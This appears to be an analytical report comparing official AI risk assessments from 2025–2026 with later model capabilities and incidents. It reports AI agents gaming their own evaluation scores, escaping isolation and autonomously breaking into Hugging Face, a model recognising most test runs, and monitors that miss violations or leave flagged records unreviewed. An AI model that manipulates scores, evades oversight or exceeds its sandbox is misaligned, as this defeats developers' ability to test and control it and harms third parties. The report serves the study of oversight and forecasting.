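| Bommasani and colleagues, California draft | Early March 2025 (inferred) | 18 March 2025 | Up to 2 weeks | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 |
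| NCSC, second AI threat assessment | Not stated, and no basis for inferring it | 7 May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 |
| Bommasani and colleagues, California final text | Late May 2025 (inferred) | 17 June 2025 | Up to 4 weeks | o3-pro | Grok 4, GPT-5 |
| UK AI Security Institute, trends report | October 2025 (newest models covered) | 18 December 2025 | 7 to 11 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

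These gaps are fairly short. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by only about 28% in eleven weeks. But a newer leading model appeared within three months of each document's publication. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, one week after the California draft was published. Publishing on the cut-off date would have added weeks at most to the time before a newer model appeared.

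The NCSC's assessments are the hardest to judge. OpenAI released o3 three weeks before the second came out, and a reader can't tell whether the analysts took it into account. They did warn that "technical surprise is likely". In the first assessment, they had assumed that no significant breakthrough would occur within two years and said this assumption should be kept under review. If they reviewed it, they published nothing about the review until the second assessment, 15 months later.

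### The late note about o3

An average growth rate can hide sudden jumps, such as the one in the eight weeks before the January 2025 report. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a model it had not yet released. Bengio responded by adding a signed Chair's note before the key findings.

He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of these tests. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments.

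The note was probably the right response. The evidence consisted of early results shared by the developer, and some of o3's gains came from using more computing power on each problem. Bengio acknowledged that there was no public information about how the model would do on real, open-ended work. The writers would have had little solid evidence to add to the chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But because these chapters weren't changed, an official who turned straight to one of them would have missed the warning.

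In the note, Bengio also mentions DeepSeek's R1, which came out on 20 January, nine days before the report. The text could still change that late, so layout and printing can't explain much of the eight-week gap. However, a note signed by one person is easier to add than a revised chapter, because the other 95 experts don't have to agree with it.

Some later publications relied on the January report and so repeated evidence that was already old. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues based its summary of current capabilities and risks directly on the January report, adding a few newer results. The final version appeared in June, more than six months after writing on the January report had stopped. A reader who looked only at the California report's dates would have thought the evidence was much more recent.

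### Two years of tests before a trends report

AISI began testing models in November 2023 and published its first public analysis of trends 25 months later, after studying more than 30 systems. It published individual results in the meantime, starting with the April 2024 tests, but outsiders had no way to see how fast the results were changing.

A post about one model cannot show how capabilities change across models over time. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months and described that figure as an upper bound, so the true pace could have been faster. The best success rate on tests of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet rose from under 5% to over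 60%.

Some of the milestones in the trends report were old by then:

- Models first did better than biology PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions in early 2024, nearly two years before publication.
- A model first outperformed experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in mid-2024, about 18 months before.
- Models first wrote feasible protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) in late 2024, about a year before.
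- Models first beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025, about six months before.

These periods overstate the delay somewhat. AISI had already reported headline results on chemistry and biology in May 2024, and it may have tested some models well after their release.

AISI had good reasons not to publish trends straight away. When its chair joined the government in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher, and the team still had to write most of its tests. A trend also needs results from several generations of models. But AISI did not have to wait for every generation to be released. The report includes models from 2022, before the institute existed, which its staff must have tested retrospectively. They could probably have published a rougher version a year earlier.

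The October cut-off is also puzzling. On 26 November, AISI wrote about its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but the trends report appeared three weeks later without that model. Those tests may not have been comparable with the ones in the report, and adding a model to dozens of charts takes work. Still, AISI's staff knew more about frontier models in December than they included in the report.

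In the UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI was building the ability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". That may well have been true inside government, but people outside it learned about the trends only after they had emerged. The government did promise to publish the report regularly.

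### California's draft and final text

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academics for advice on regulating frontier models. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), announced that December that it would publish a draft, collect comments and finish by summer 2025. The draft came out on 18 March 2025, and the public had until 8 April to respond, according to CalMatters. The group received over 60 submissions and published the final text on 17 June, ten weeks after comments closed.

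In the draft, Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence that AI could contribute to cyberattacks and biological weapons as "inconclusive", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). In the final text, they added that the evidence had grown "even since the release of the draft". They were referring to evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of AI.

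Much of what they cited was new. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May. But two of the documents dated from late February, about three weeks before the draft and early enough for it to cite them. In one, OpenAI rated a model's risk as "Medium" in several categories. In the other, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter protection.

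Public comment made this report more current. Several people told the group that the draft's description of AI was out of date, and the group added several paragraphs of recent evidence in response. The extra three months also mattered less to readers because legislators could read the March draft while they waited.

The final text was only partly updated, however. It still has the sentence calling the evidence inconclusive, and it still lists the leading models as of March 2025. The old sentence is compatible with the new one, since evidence can grow and remain inconclusive, but the two encourage different responses. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, quoted the new sentence in a California State Senate press release on the risk of catastrophic damage from powerful models.

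### What the delay buys

Delay is usually defended as a way to make assessments more accurate and keep dangerous detail out of print. Some of the time clearly does improve accuracy, but the checks that do this mostly come before the cut-off, while testers are still gathering results, so they are a weak defence of the weeks after it. For example, AISI had an AI system grade the laboratory protocols that models wrote, then checked a selection of them in a real laboratory. Without that check, readers would have had only the AI system's grades to rely on. AISI's staff also spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to one model, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Without this work, the published score would have been too low.

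Secrecy is a better reason to leave details out of a report than to delay it. Once AISI has decided never to describe its high-risk tasks, applying that rule to a new report should take little time. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the finding that models outperform biologists on a private set of questions. Delay is easier to justify when a report would reveal a weakness that has not been fixed. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the wait to publish such findings can end once the developer repairs the weakness.

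Letting a developer review an assessment before publication is worth some delay, because the developer can correct factual errors and spot details that would compromise its security. But the developer also has an interest in how and when bad news comes out. A fixed deadline for comments could allow these checks without letting the developer hold up publication.

Holding a finished report until a summit doesn't make it more accurate or safer. A minister may be more likely to read a report that arrives just before a meeting about it, which is a benefit, but people who run hospital networks don't plan around summits. Holding finished results until a larger report is ready also delays them without improving them, unless they mean little on their own. Bengio (2025) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year, and his team began issuing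 shorter updates between editions.

None of these bodies has published the date on which a text was ready for release. In the winter of 2024–25, eight weeks passed between the end of writing and publication, but outsiders do not know how much of that time was spent checking the text and how much was spent waiting for the Paris summit.

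## Official statements compared with what models later did

A late assessment does little harm if its statements still hold when people read it. Comparing those statements fairly with what models later did requires a rule for choosing them, because anyone who knows how 2026 turned out could easily pick ones that make officials look foolish or wise.

The rule is to take checkable statements about what AI models can do, or will be able to do by some date, and record each one's wording, date and stated likelihood. Each statement then gets one of four marks:

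- Too low, if models could already do more than it said, or got there sooner than it forecast.
- Too high, if models could do less, or missed the forecast date.
- Right, if it matched what happened.
- Unresolved, if the date has not arrived or public evidence cannot settle the matter.

This section compares statements about the present with the facts at the time of publication, and forecasts with what happened afterwards. A later model can make a statement about the present outdated without making it wrong. A single outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong, so the comparison shows only on which side of the estimate the outcome fell. Some statements are too vague to assess. For example, the NCSC warned in May 2025 that "technical surprise is likely", but almost any event could count as a surprise.

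Every mark is provisional, since a developer may disclose next year that an unreleased model could already do more.

The marks below mostly concern AISI's trends report of December 2025 and the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, plus one judgement by the NCSC. They can't show how often officials are wrong in general, because a full audit would also cover the British papers of October 2023, the NCSC's first assessment, the earlier editions of the international report and the US National Academies' March 2025 report on AI in the life sciences. Most of the statements also date from a single winter, so they can be checked against at most a year of later events.

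### Cyberattacks

The NCSC was 95 to 100% confident that AI would make cybercrime more effective by 2027, according to the article by Bengio and colleagues on the pace of AI progress. Events support this, as the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. A cyberattack that month also forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools, but investigators were still working on the case.

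The NCSC's judgement was right, but a near-certain forecast that comes true is weak evidence about the forecaster. The outcome supports the NCSC's 97.5% forecast over a 60% forecast by a factor of only 1.6. If the judgement had been wrong, the evidence would have favoured the 60% forecast by a factor of 16.

In the 2026 international report, Bengio and colleagues made the much riskier statement that general-purpose AI systems had not been reported to conduct end-to-end cyberattacks in the real world. An end-to-end attack runs from finding a target to achieving the attacker's aim without human involvement. The statement was correct based on the public evidence, because people had still made the key decisions in the intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

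That stopped being true in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes the breach as autonomous and says it happened during safety testing. Four months later, AISI's directors described it to the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to a summary of the letter in the German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

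*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were active online in large numbers by June. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the events were much worse than the first announcements had implied. The three writers believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which gives them a motive to present the episode in the worst light, but they link to accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR that readers can check.

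The sentence from Bengio and colleagues is about what AI systems have done, whatever the intention, so it covers the Hugging Face breach even though their chapter deals with malicious use and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack anyone. The lack of a human attacker makes the breach stronger evidence of what AI systems can do, because no expert chose the target or helped the agents when they got stuck. The breach is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, since few of them could run hundreds of agents on a leading developer's models.

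The statement may have been out of date even earlier, by 18 June, if OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal counts as end-to-end. The Australian government did not hear about the intrusion until September. The statement stayed in the current edition of the international report, although politicians were by then working from newer information. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient in light of the Hugging Face incident.

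Bengio and colleagues also wrote that autonomous attacks were limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without help. This too was a fair description of the published evidence. In April and May, however, two versions of Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in some of their attempts. Most people would not call either version reliable, but an attacker can try again after a failed attempt.

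Bengio and colleagues also wrote in that chapter that people working together with AI remained the dominant arrangement in cyber operations, and this third claim has held up better so far. One autonomous attack is enough to make a statement that none has been reported out of date, but it is little evidence of how most attackers work. No public count shows whether the balance has changed.

A selection of examples can mislead even when each one is accurate. Bengio and colleagues illustrated how uneven AI's hacking skills were with a system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school competition but solved nothing in a professional one. Seven weeks earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had reported testing the first model that could complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Different models and tests could easily produce both results, but an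 official who read only the competition example would have thought the best models were much less capable.

The same chapter described breaking encryption as beyond current AI, because it requires precise numerical reasoning that the systems lacked. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some of the mathematical problems behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack did not break the American standards. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in the same week, US security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography, and eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. These events don't show that the chapter's claim was wrong in February. The chapter may have been right about the missing skill and still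 have reassured readers too much, because a model can find a weakness in the mathematics without doing the cipher's calculations.

### How fast models take on longer work

Officials have had some success in judging the overall pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues compared developments during 2025 with the previous edition of their report and found them largely consistent with the rapid trajectories it had outlined. They cited agents that complete longer tasks with less supervision, the spread of methods that use more computing power per answer, and hundreds of billions of dollars in planned data centres. The previous edition deserves credit for this, but the team was checking its own series, and "largely consistent" is a generous standard. A government that had read that edition and planned for slow progress would still have been unprepared.

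They project that, if the trend of the past six years continues, AI systems will have an 80% success rate on software projects lasting hours by 2027–2028 and on projects lasting days by the end of the decade. These dates assume that systems could complete 30-minute projects at that rate in December 2025 and that the length doubles every seven months. If it doubled every 4.5 months, the dates would be much earlier.

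| Task length at 80% success | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | September 2027 | January 2027 |
| 16 hours (two working days) | November 2028 | October 2027 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | August 2029 | April 2028 |

If the 30-minute figure describes GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, every date moves about four months earlier.

Neither projection can be checked yet. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 doesn't settle the first one, because it applies to a 50% success rate. One can't simply convert it to an 80% horizon, since the ratio between the two can differ from model to model. AISI's letter cited OpenAI's figures on its own research. According to ai-monitor, agents at OpenAI complete almost half of the multi-hour research tasks without human help, which is impressive for real work but still far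 from 80%.

The UN panel reported a faster recent pace, so the seven-month trend was probably already too slow when Bengio and colleagues extended it. If their projected dates are wrong, they are more likely to be too late than too early. But Bengio and colleagues also warned that the test tasks leave out obstacles such as incomplete information and coordination with others, and that success rates fall as tasks get longer. An office could find models disappointing on day-long projects even after they reach the projected horizon.

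In an unofficial forecast from April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) extended a trend to suggest that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take a human expert a full working week. That is more than two years before the August 2029 date in the table. Two technical choices can produce most of such a gap, even between forecasters who agree on every measurement. Lowering the required success rate to 50%, which raises the starting task length from 30 minutes to two hours, brings the date forward to June 2028. Also shortening the doubling time to 4.5 months brings it to July 2027.

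The 2026 report's FrontierMath forecast was clearly too low. Within five months, a model passed the score that experts had given a 50% chance of being reached by 2030. The forecast about AI speeding up its own development remains open. It concerned whether six years' worth of progress could soon happen in two, a threefold speedup. ai-monitor reports that METR now estimates from companies' internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as before because of AI's help. The estimate has moved much closer to the forecasters' threshold but is still below it.

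### AISI's revised doubling times

In the executive summary of its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute says that the length of cyber tasks "is doubling" roughly every eight months. It calls this doubling time an upper bound only in the body of the report.

By February 2026, with newer models included, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months. In its November letter, it added that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to Woollacott. If models could handle one-hour cyber tasks in July 2025, by November 2026 they would handle four-hour tasks with a doubling time of eight months, or tasks of just over nine hours with a doubling time of five months.

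The body of the report was right, because a doubling time of under five months is within the bound. The summary is harder to rate. AISI warned that readers should not treat the report as a forecast and that it might generally underestimate the ceiling of models' capabilities. Eight months may also have been accurate for the models the report covered, none of them newer than October 2025. But "is doubling" describes the present, and the report came out in mid-December, only about two months before AISI had a much faster estimate. The summary's rating is therefore "too low", though bigger computing budgets in AISI's tests may explain some of the change.

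Few ministers read past an executive summary, so the missing words "upper bound" probably mattered more than any error in the estimate.

### Biology

Statements about biology are harder to check because researchers publish less. Bengio and colleagues reported that scientists had recently used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. This was the first time generative AI had designed something on the scale of a whole genome. They noted that the virus infects bacteria, not people.

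Whether that result makes an earlier official statement out of date can depend on a few words. A statement that AI could not design any viral genome would now be out of date, but the experiment does not contradict a statement that AI could not design a virus capable of infecting people. Both could have been right when officials published them, and a hurried reader might not have noticed the difference.

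In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that general-purpose models could find the DNA sequences needed for a common laboratory design task but struggled to complete the whole design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI tested this directly, so the statement was right for those models, but it doesn't cover newer ones. A model that is better at long tasks in general could plausibly get the order right.

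The two documents also differ on how much AI helps beginners. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence mixed and wanted larger studies. AISI's report, published after their cut-off, includes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a demanding laboratory procedure. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is a large effect, but writing feasible instructions is much easier than carrying them out. It was reasonable to call the evidence mixed in February, but larger laboratory studies are needed to determine whether it still is.

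### Loss of control

Officials' statements about loss of control are the hardest to check. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had similarly spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems and stressed that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library.

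The AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to the prime minister is dated 29 November, and the government released it the next day. The institute's directors wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to ...", and they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes these passages, along with the directors' admission that they "remain highly uncertain".

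Much of the evidence in the letter came from the companies, as ai-monitor describes it:

- Each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.
- AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic estimated this share using ratings from its own models.
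- About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read only about 50 of those.

The last figure is the most relevant to control. If people picked the 50 records at random, and one in a hundred flagged records revealed a serious problem, they would have about a 60% chance of missing every serious one. Anthropic presumably doesn't pick at random, which should improve the odds of finding one, but it then depends on software to choose what people see.

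In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although AISI had tried to disguise them. This supports the February warning by Bengio and colleagues about models that recognise tests. When AISI had Astra check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known violations, but 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. The reasoning may have contained excuses that Astra accepted.

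The two official judgements are compatible, because Bengio and colleagues described the systems of early 2026, while AISI's directors wrote about where developments were heading. In the quoted passages, neither group claimed that a current model could escape for good. Even so, an official who read "lack the capabilities" in February and the letter in November would reasonably conclude that the outlook had worsened considerably in ten months.

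People still disagree about whether the February judgement was right, and both sides can cite the July breach. The agents got around their isolation, worked together for days without OpenAI noticing and attacked another company. A critic can say that Bengio and colleagues thought exactly these abilities were missing. A defender can reply that the episode ended. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves relay a description of groups of agents that ended and started again over the summer, which is not a permanent loss of control. The July agents were also newer than the systems described in the February report.

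A deeper problem with the definition is that a "clear path to regaining control" depends not only on the model but also on how closely a company watches its agents and how quickly it can shut them down. A model that couldn't escape from a careful developer might escape from a careless one. A statement about capabilities alone therefore can't establish whether a model could escape, and tests can't fully establish it either when the model usually recognises that it is being tested.

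Experts disagree about what comes next. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause in development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. Even if Christiano turned out to be right, that would not show that the systems of February had the necessary abilities.

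AISI's statement was narrower and, in principle, easier to check. In December 2025 it reported that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves to other computers. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the agents of summer 2026 sought resources and internet access, which is close to what AISI was looking for but not the same as making copies.

As with Mythos Preview in April, higher levels of government stated the message with more certainty. Burnham read AISI's words "highly uncertain" to a parliamentary committee, but the Prime Minister's Office left them out of its announcement, which quoted him saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The announcement also said that models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That claim is too strong, because one group had suggested in April 2025 that week-long software tasks might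 be possible by early 2027.

### The marks

Each statement about the present is marked as of the day it was published, and the last column gives its status in early December 2026.

| Statement | Source and date | Stated likelihood | Mark | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027 | NCSC, May 2025 | 95–100% | Right | Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in November 2026 |
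| No end-to-end AI cyberattack reported in the real world | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stated as fact | Right | Overtaken by July 2026 |
| AI cannot reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stated as fact | Right | Partly overtaken in April and May 2026 |
| People working with AI is the dominant arrangement in cyber operations | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stated as fact | Right | No public count |
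| AI lacks the numerical reasoning needed to break encryption | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stated as fact | Right | A model has found a new attack by another route |
| Cyber task length doubles roughly every eight months (summary) | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Stated as fact | Too low | Under five months by February 2026, and faster since |
| The same, as an upper bound (body of the report) | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Upper bound | Right | Still within the bound |
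| Progress largely matched the previous edition's rapid trajectories | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stated as fact | Right | Faster growth in measured time horizons |
| Hours-long software projects by 2027–2028, at 80% success | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | If the trend continues | Unresolved | Growth has been faster than the assumed trend |
| Days-long software projects by 2030, at 80% success | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | If the trend continues | Unresolved | Growth has been faster than the assumed trend |
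| 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts quoted by Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 50% | Too low | 88% on a harder set by July 2026 |
| Six years of AI progress compressed into two | Forecasters quoted by Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 20% or 8% | Unresolved | METR estimates a doubling of speed, not a tripling |
| Dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models recognise tests | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | "Could" | Right | GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85% of AISI's test runs |
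| Models struggle to complete a common DNA design task | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Stated as fact | Right | Unresolved for newer models |
| Evidence that AI helps novices with biological weapons tasks is mixed | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stated as fact | Right | Larger laboratory studies still needed |
| No evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Stated as fact | Right | Agents sought resources and internet access in summer 2026 |
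| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Stated as fact | Unresolved | Disputed after the July breach and AISI's letter |

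## Whether the errors lean toward underestimation

Of the seventeen statements marked above, two were too low and none was too high, which could be a pattern or chance. The signed error of a statement is the stated figure minus the true one, so an official who says that models can manage 30-minute tasks when they can manage 40-minute ones has an error of minus 10 minutes. Random errors fall on both sides of zero, so their average moves towards zero as more statements come in, whereas a systematic error leans one way and doesn't average out.

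Out-of-date assessments lean toward underestimation even when the judgement behind them was sound. If ten officials measured the best model perfectly and everyone read their results a year later, all ten results would look too low because capability had grown since. The marks compare statements about the present with the facts on the day of publication, which avoids most of this problem. Some of it remains because weeks or months passed between the evidence cut-off and that day.

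### Counting the errors on each side

The simplest check for a lean is a sign test, which ignores the size of the errors and counts how many fall on each side. Take an invented example in which 9 of 11 wrong statements were too low and 2 were too high. If errors in both directions were equally likely, this would be like getting at least nine heads in eleven coin tosses. There are 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses, of which 55 have nine heads, 11 have ten and 1 has eleven, so the chance is

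(55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 ≈ 3.3%

Three percent would be fairly good evidence of a lean if the errors were independent, but official statements overlap a lot. If six of the nine low statements relied on the same estimate of how fast time horizons grow, they would amount to one error. The count would then be 4 low out of 6, and chance alone would produce at least four low errors out of six 34% of the time.

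The choice of statements can also create a lean, because which failed predictions people remember depends on their views. Someone worried about AI will collect confident claims that machines would never do something they later did, while a sceptic will collect predictions of disasters that never came.

Vague wording makes this worse because it tends to make warnings hard to disprove. "AI systems cannot yet do this" is wrong as soon as one system does it, while "AI could help criminals do this" is almost impossible to show to be an overestimate. If officials state limits precisely and dangers vaguely, nearly all the errors anyone can identify will be underestimates. Even a precise claim that a model can do something is hard to refute, because defenders of the claim can always say that the testers should have tried harder.

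The marks are weak evidence about whether the errors lean toward underestimation. Eleven statements were right, four were unresolved and two were too low. If errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, two errors would both be too low 25% of the time. One of the two was a forecast by outside experts that Bengio and colleagues quoted, and the mark for the other depended on whether a summary included the words "upper bound".

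The projection of hours-long software projects by 2027–2028 is arguably a third underestimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so the projection was too slow if three hours counts as "hours". Even if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, three errors would all be underestimates one time in eight.

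The size of the miss is more informative than the number of misses. Starting from 30 minutes in December 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 49 minutes by May, and Mythos Preview managed nearly four times that. If the 30-minute figure dates from August 2025 instead, the model still managed about two and a half times the projected time. METR changed its tasks in between, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

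### Warnings about harm

Officials may underestimate a model's capabilities and still overestimate the harm it will do.

Before the 2024 elections, officials in several countries warned that AI-generated content could mislead voters. They were right about how people would use AI. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the state's primary. It is much harder to establish whether such fakes changed any result, because nobody can rerun an election without them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments, but it may add little to a campaign that already has plenty of human propagandists. The warning that fakes "could" mislead voters therefore can't be called an overestimate, but there was much weaker support for reading it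 as a forecast of stolen elections.

Biological weapons offer a better test, because researchers can measure how much AI helps a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who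 had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI tended to get further before they stopped, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

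That range runs from some hindrance to a good deal of help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never showed them a picture of their work.

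#### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2 times |
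| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The 27% estimate was far too high. With 4 successes in 77, the true success rate for people with AI was probably between about 1% and 13%.

It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. They also expected nearly twice as many people to succeed without it as actually did, which suggests that they underestimated how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. Their forecasts imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial doesn't rule that out, because its confidence interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times. The virologists were the furthest off on the success rates with and without AI, but they expected the smallest effect from it. The groups of forecasters were small, so the gaps between them are uncertain. But when Parry and colleagues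 repeatedly resampled the forecasts, superforecasters predicted the lowest success rates and virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of the samples.

#### Paper and laboratory

The trial's result is striking because models of the same generation helped beginners a great deal on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of them.

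Measured help on paper has also grown over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Two from 2024 found no significant effect, one of them with 30 experts using Claude 3. A later trial found that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The studies used different tasks and participants, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a null result from one generation of models is a poor guide to the next.

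This may well apply to the laboratory trial too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed only a computer, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as getting past the planning stage, but the review found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage might have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

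If they are right, the lack of practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it seemed, and better advice could help more people succeed. It might not, because the people with bad plans may also have been worse in the laboratory, and nobody has yet repeated the full trial with newer models.

Small trials can easily miss a real effect. In November 2026 the American developer Reflection compared how much its new model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan dangerous laboratory work in five hours. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the sample was small, that one participant was a major outlier and that the result was not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers "material" help. Because the trial compared the two models only with each other, it also can't show how much better people did than they would have without AI.

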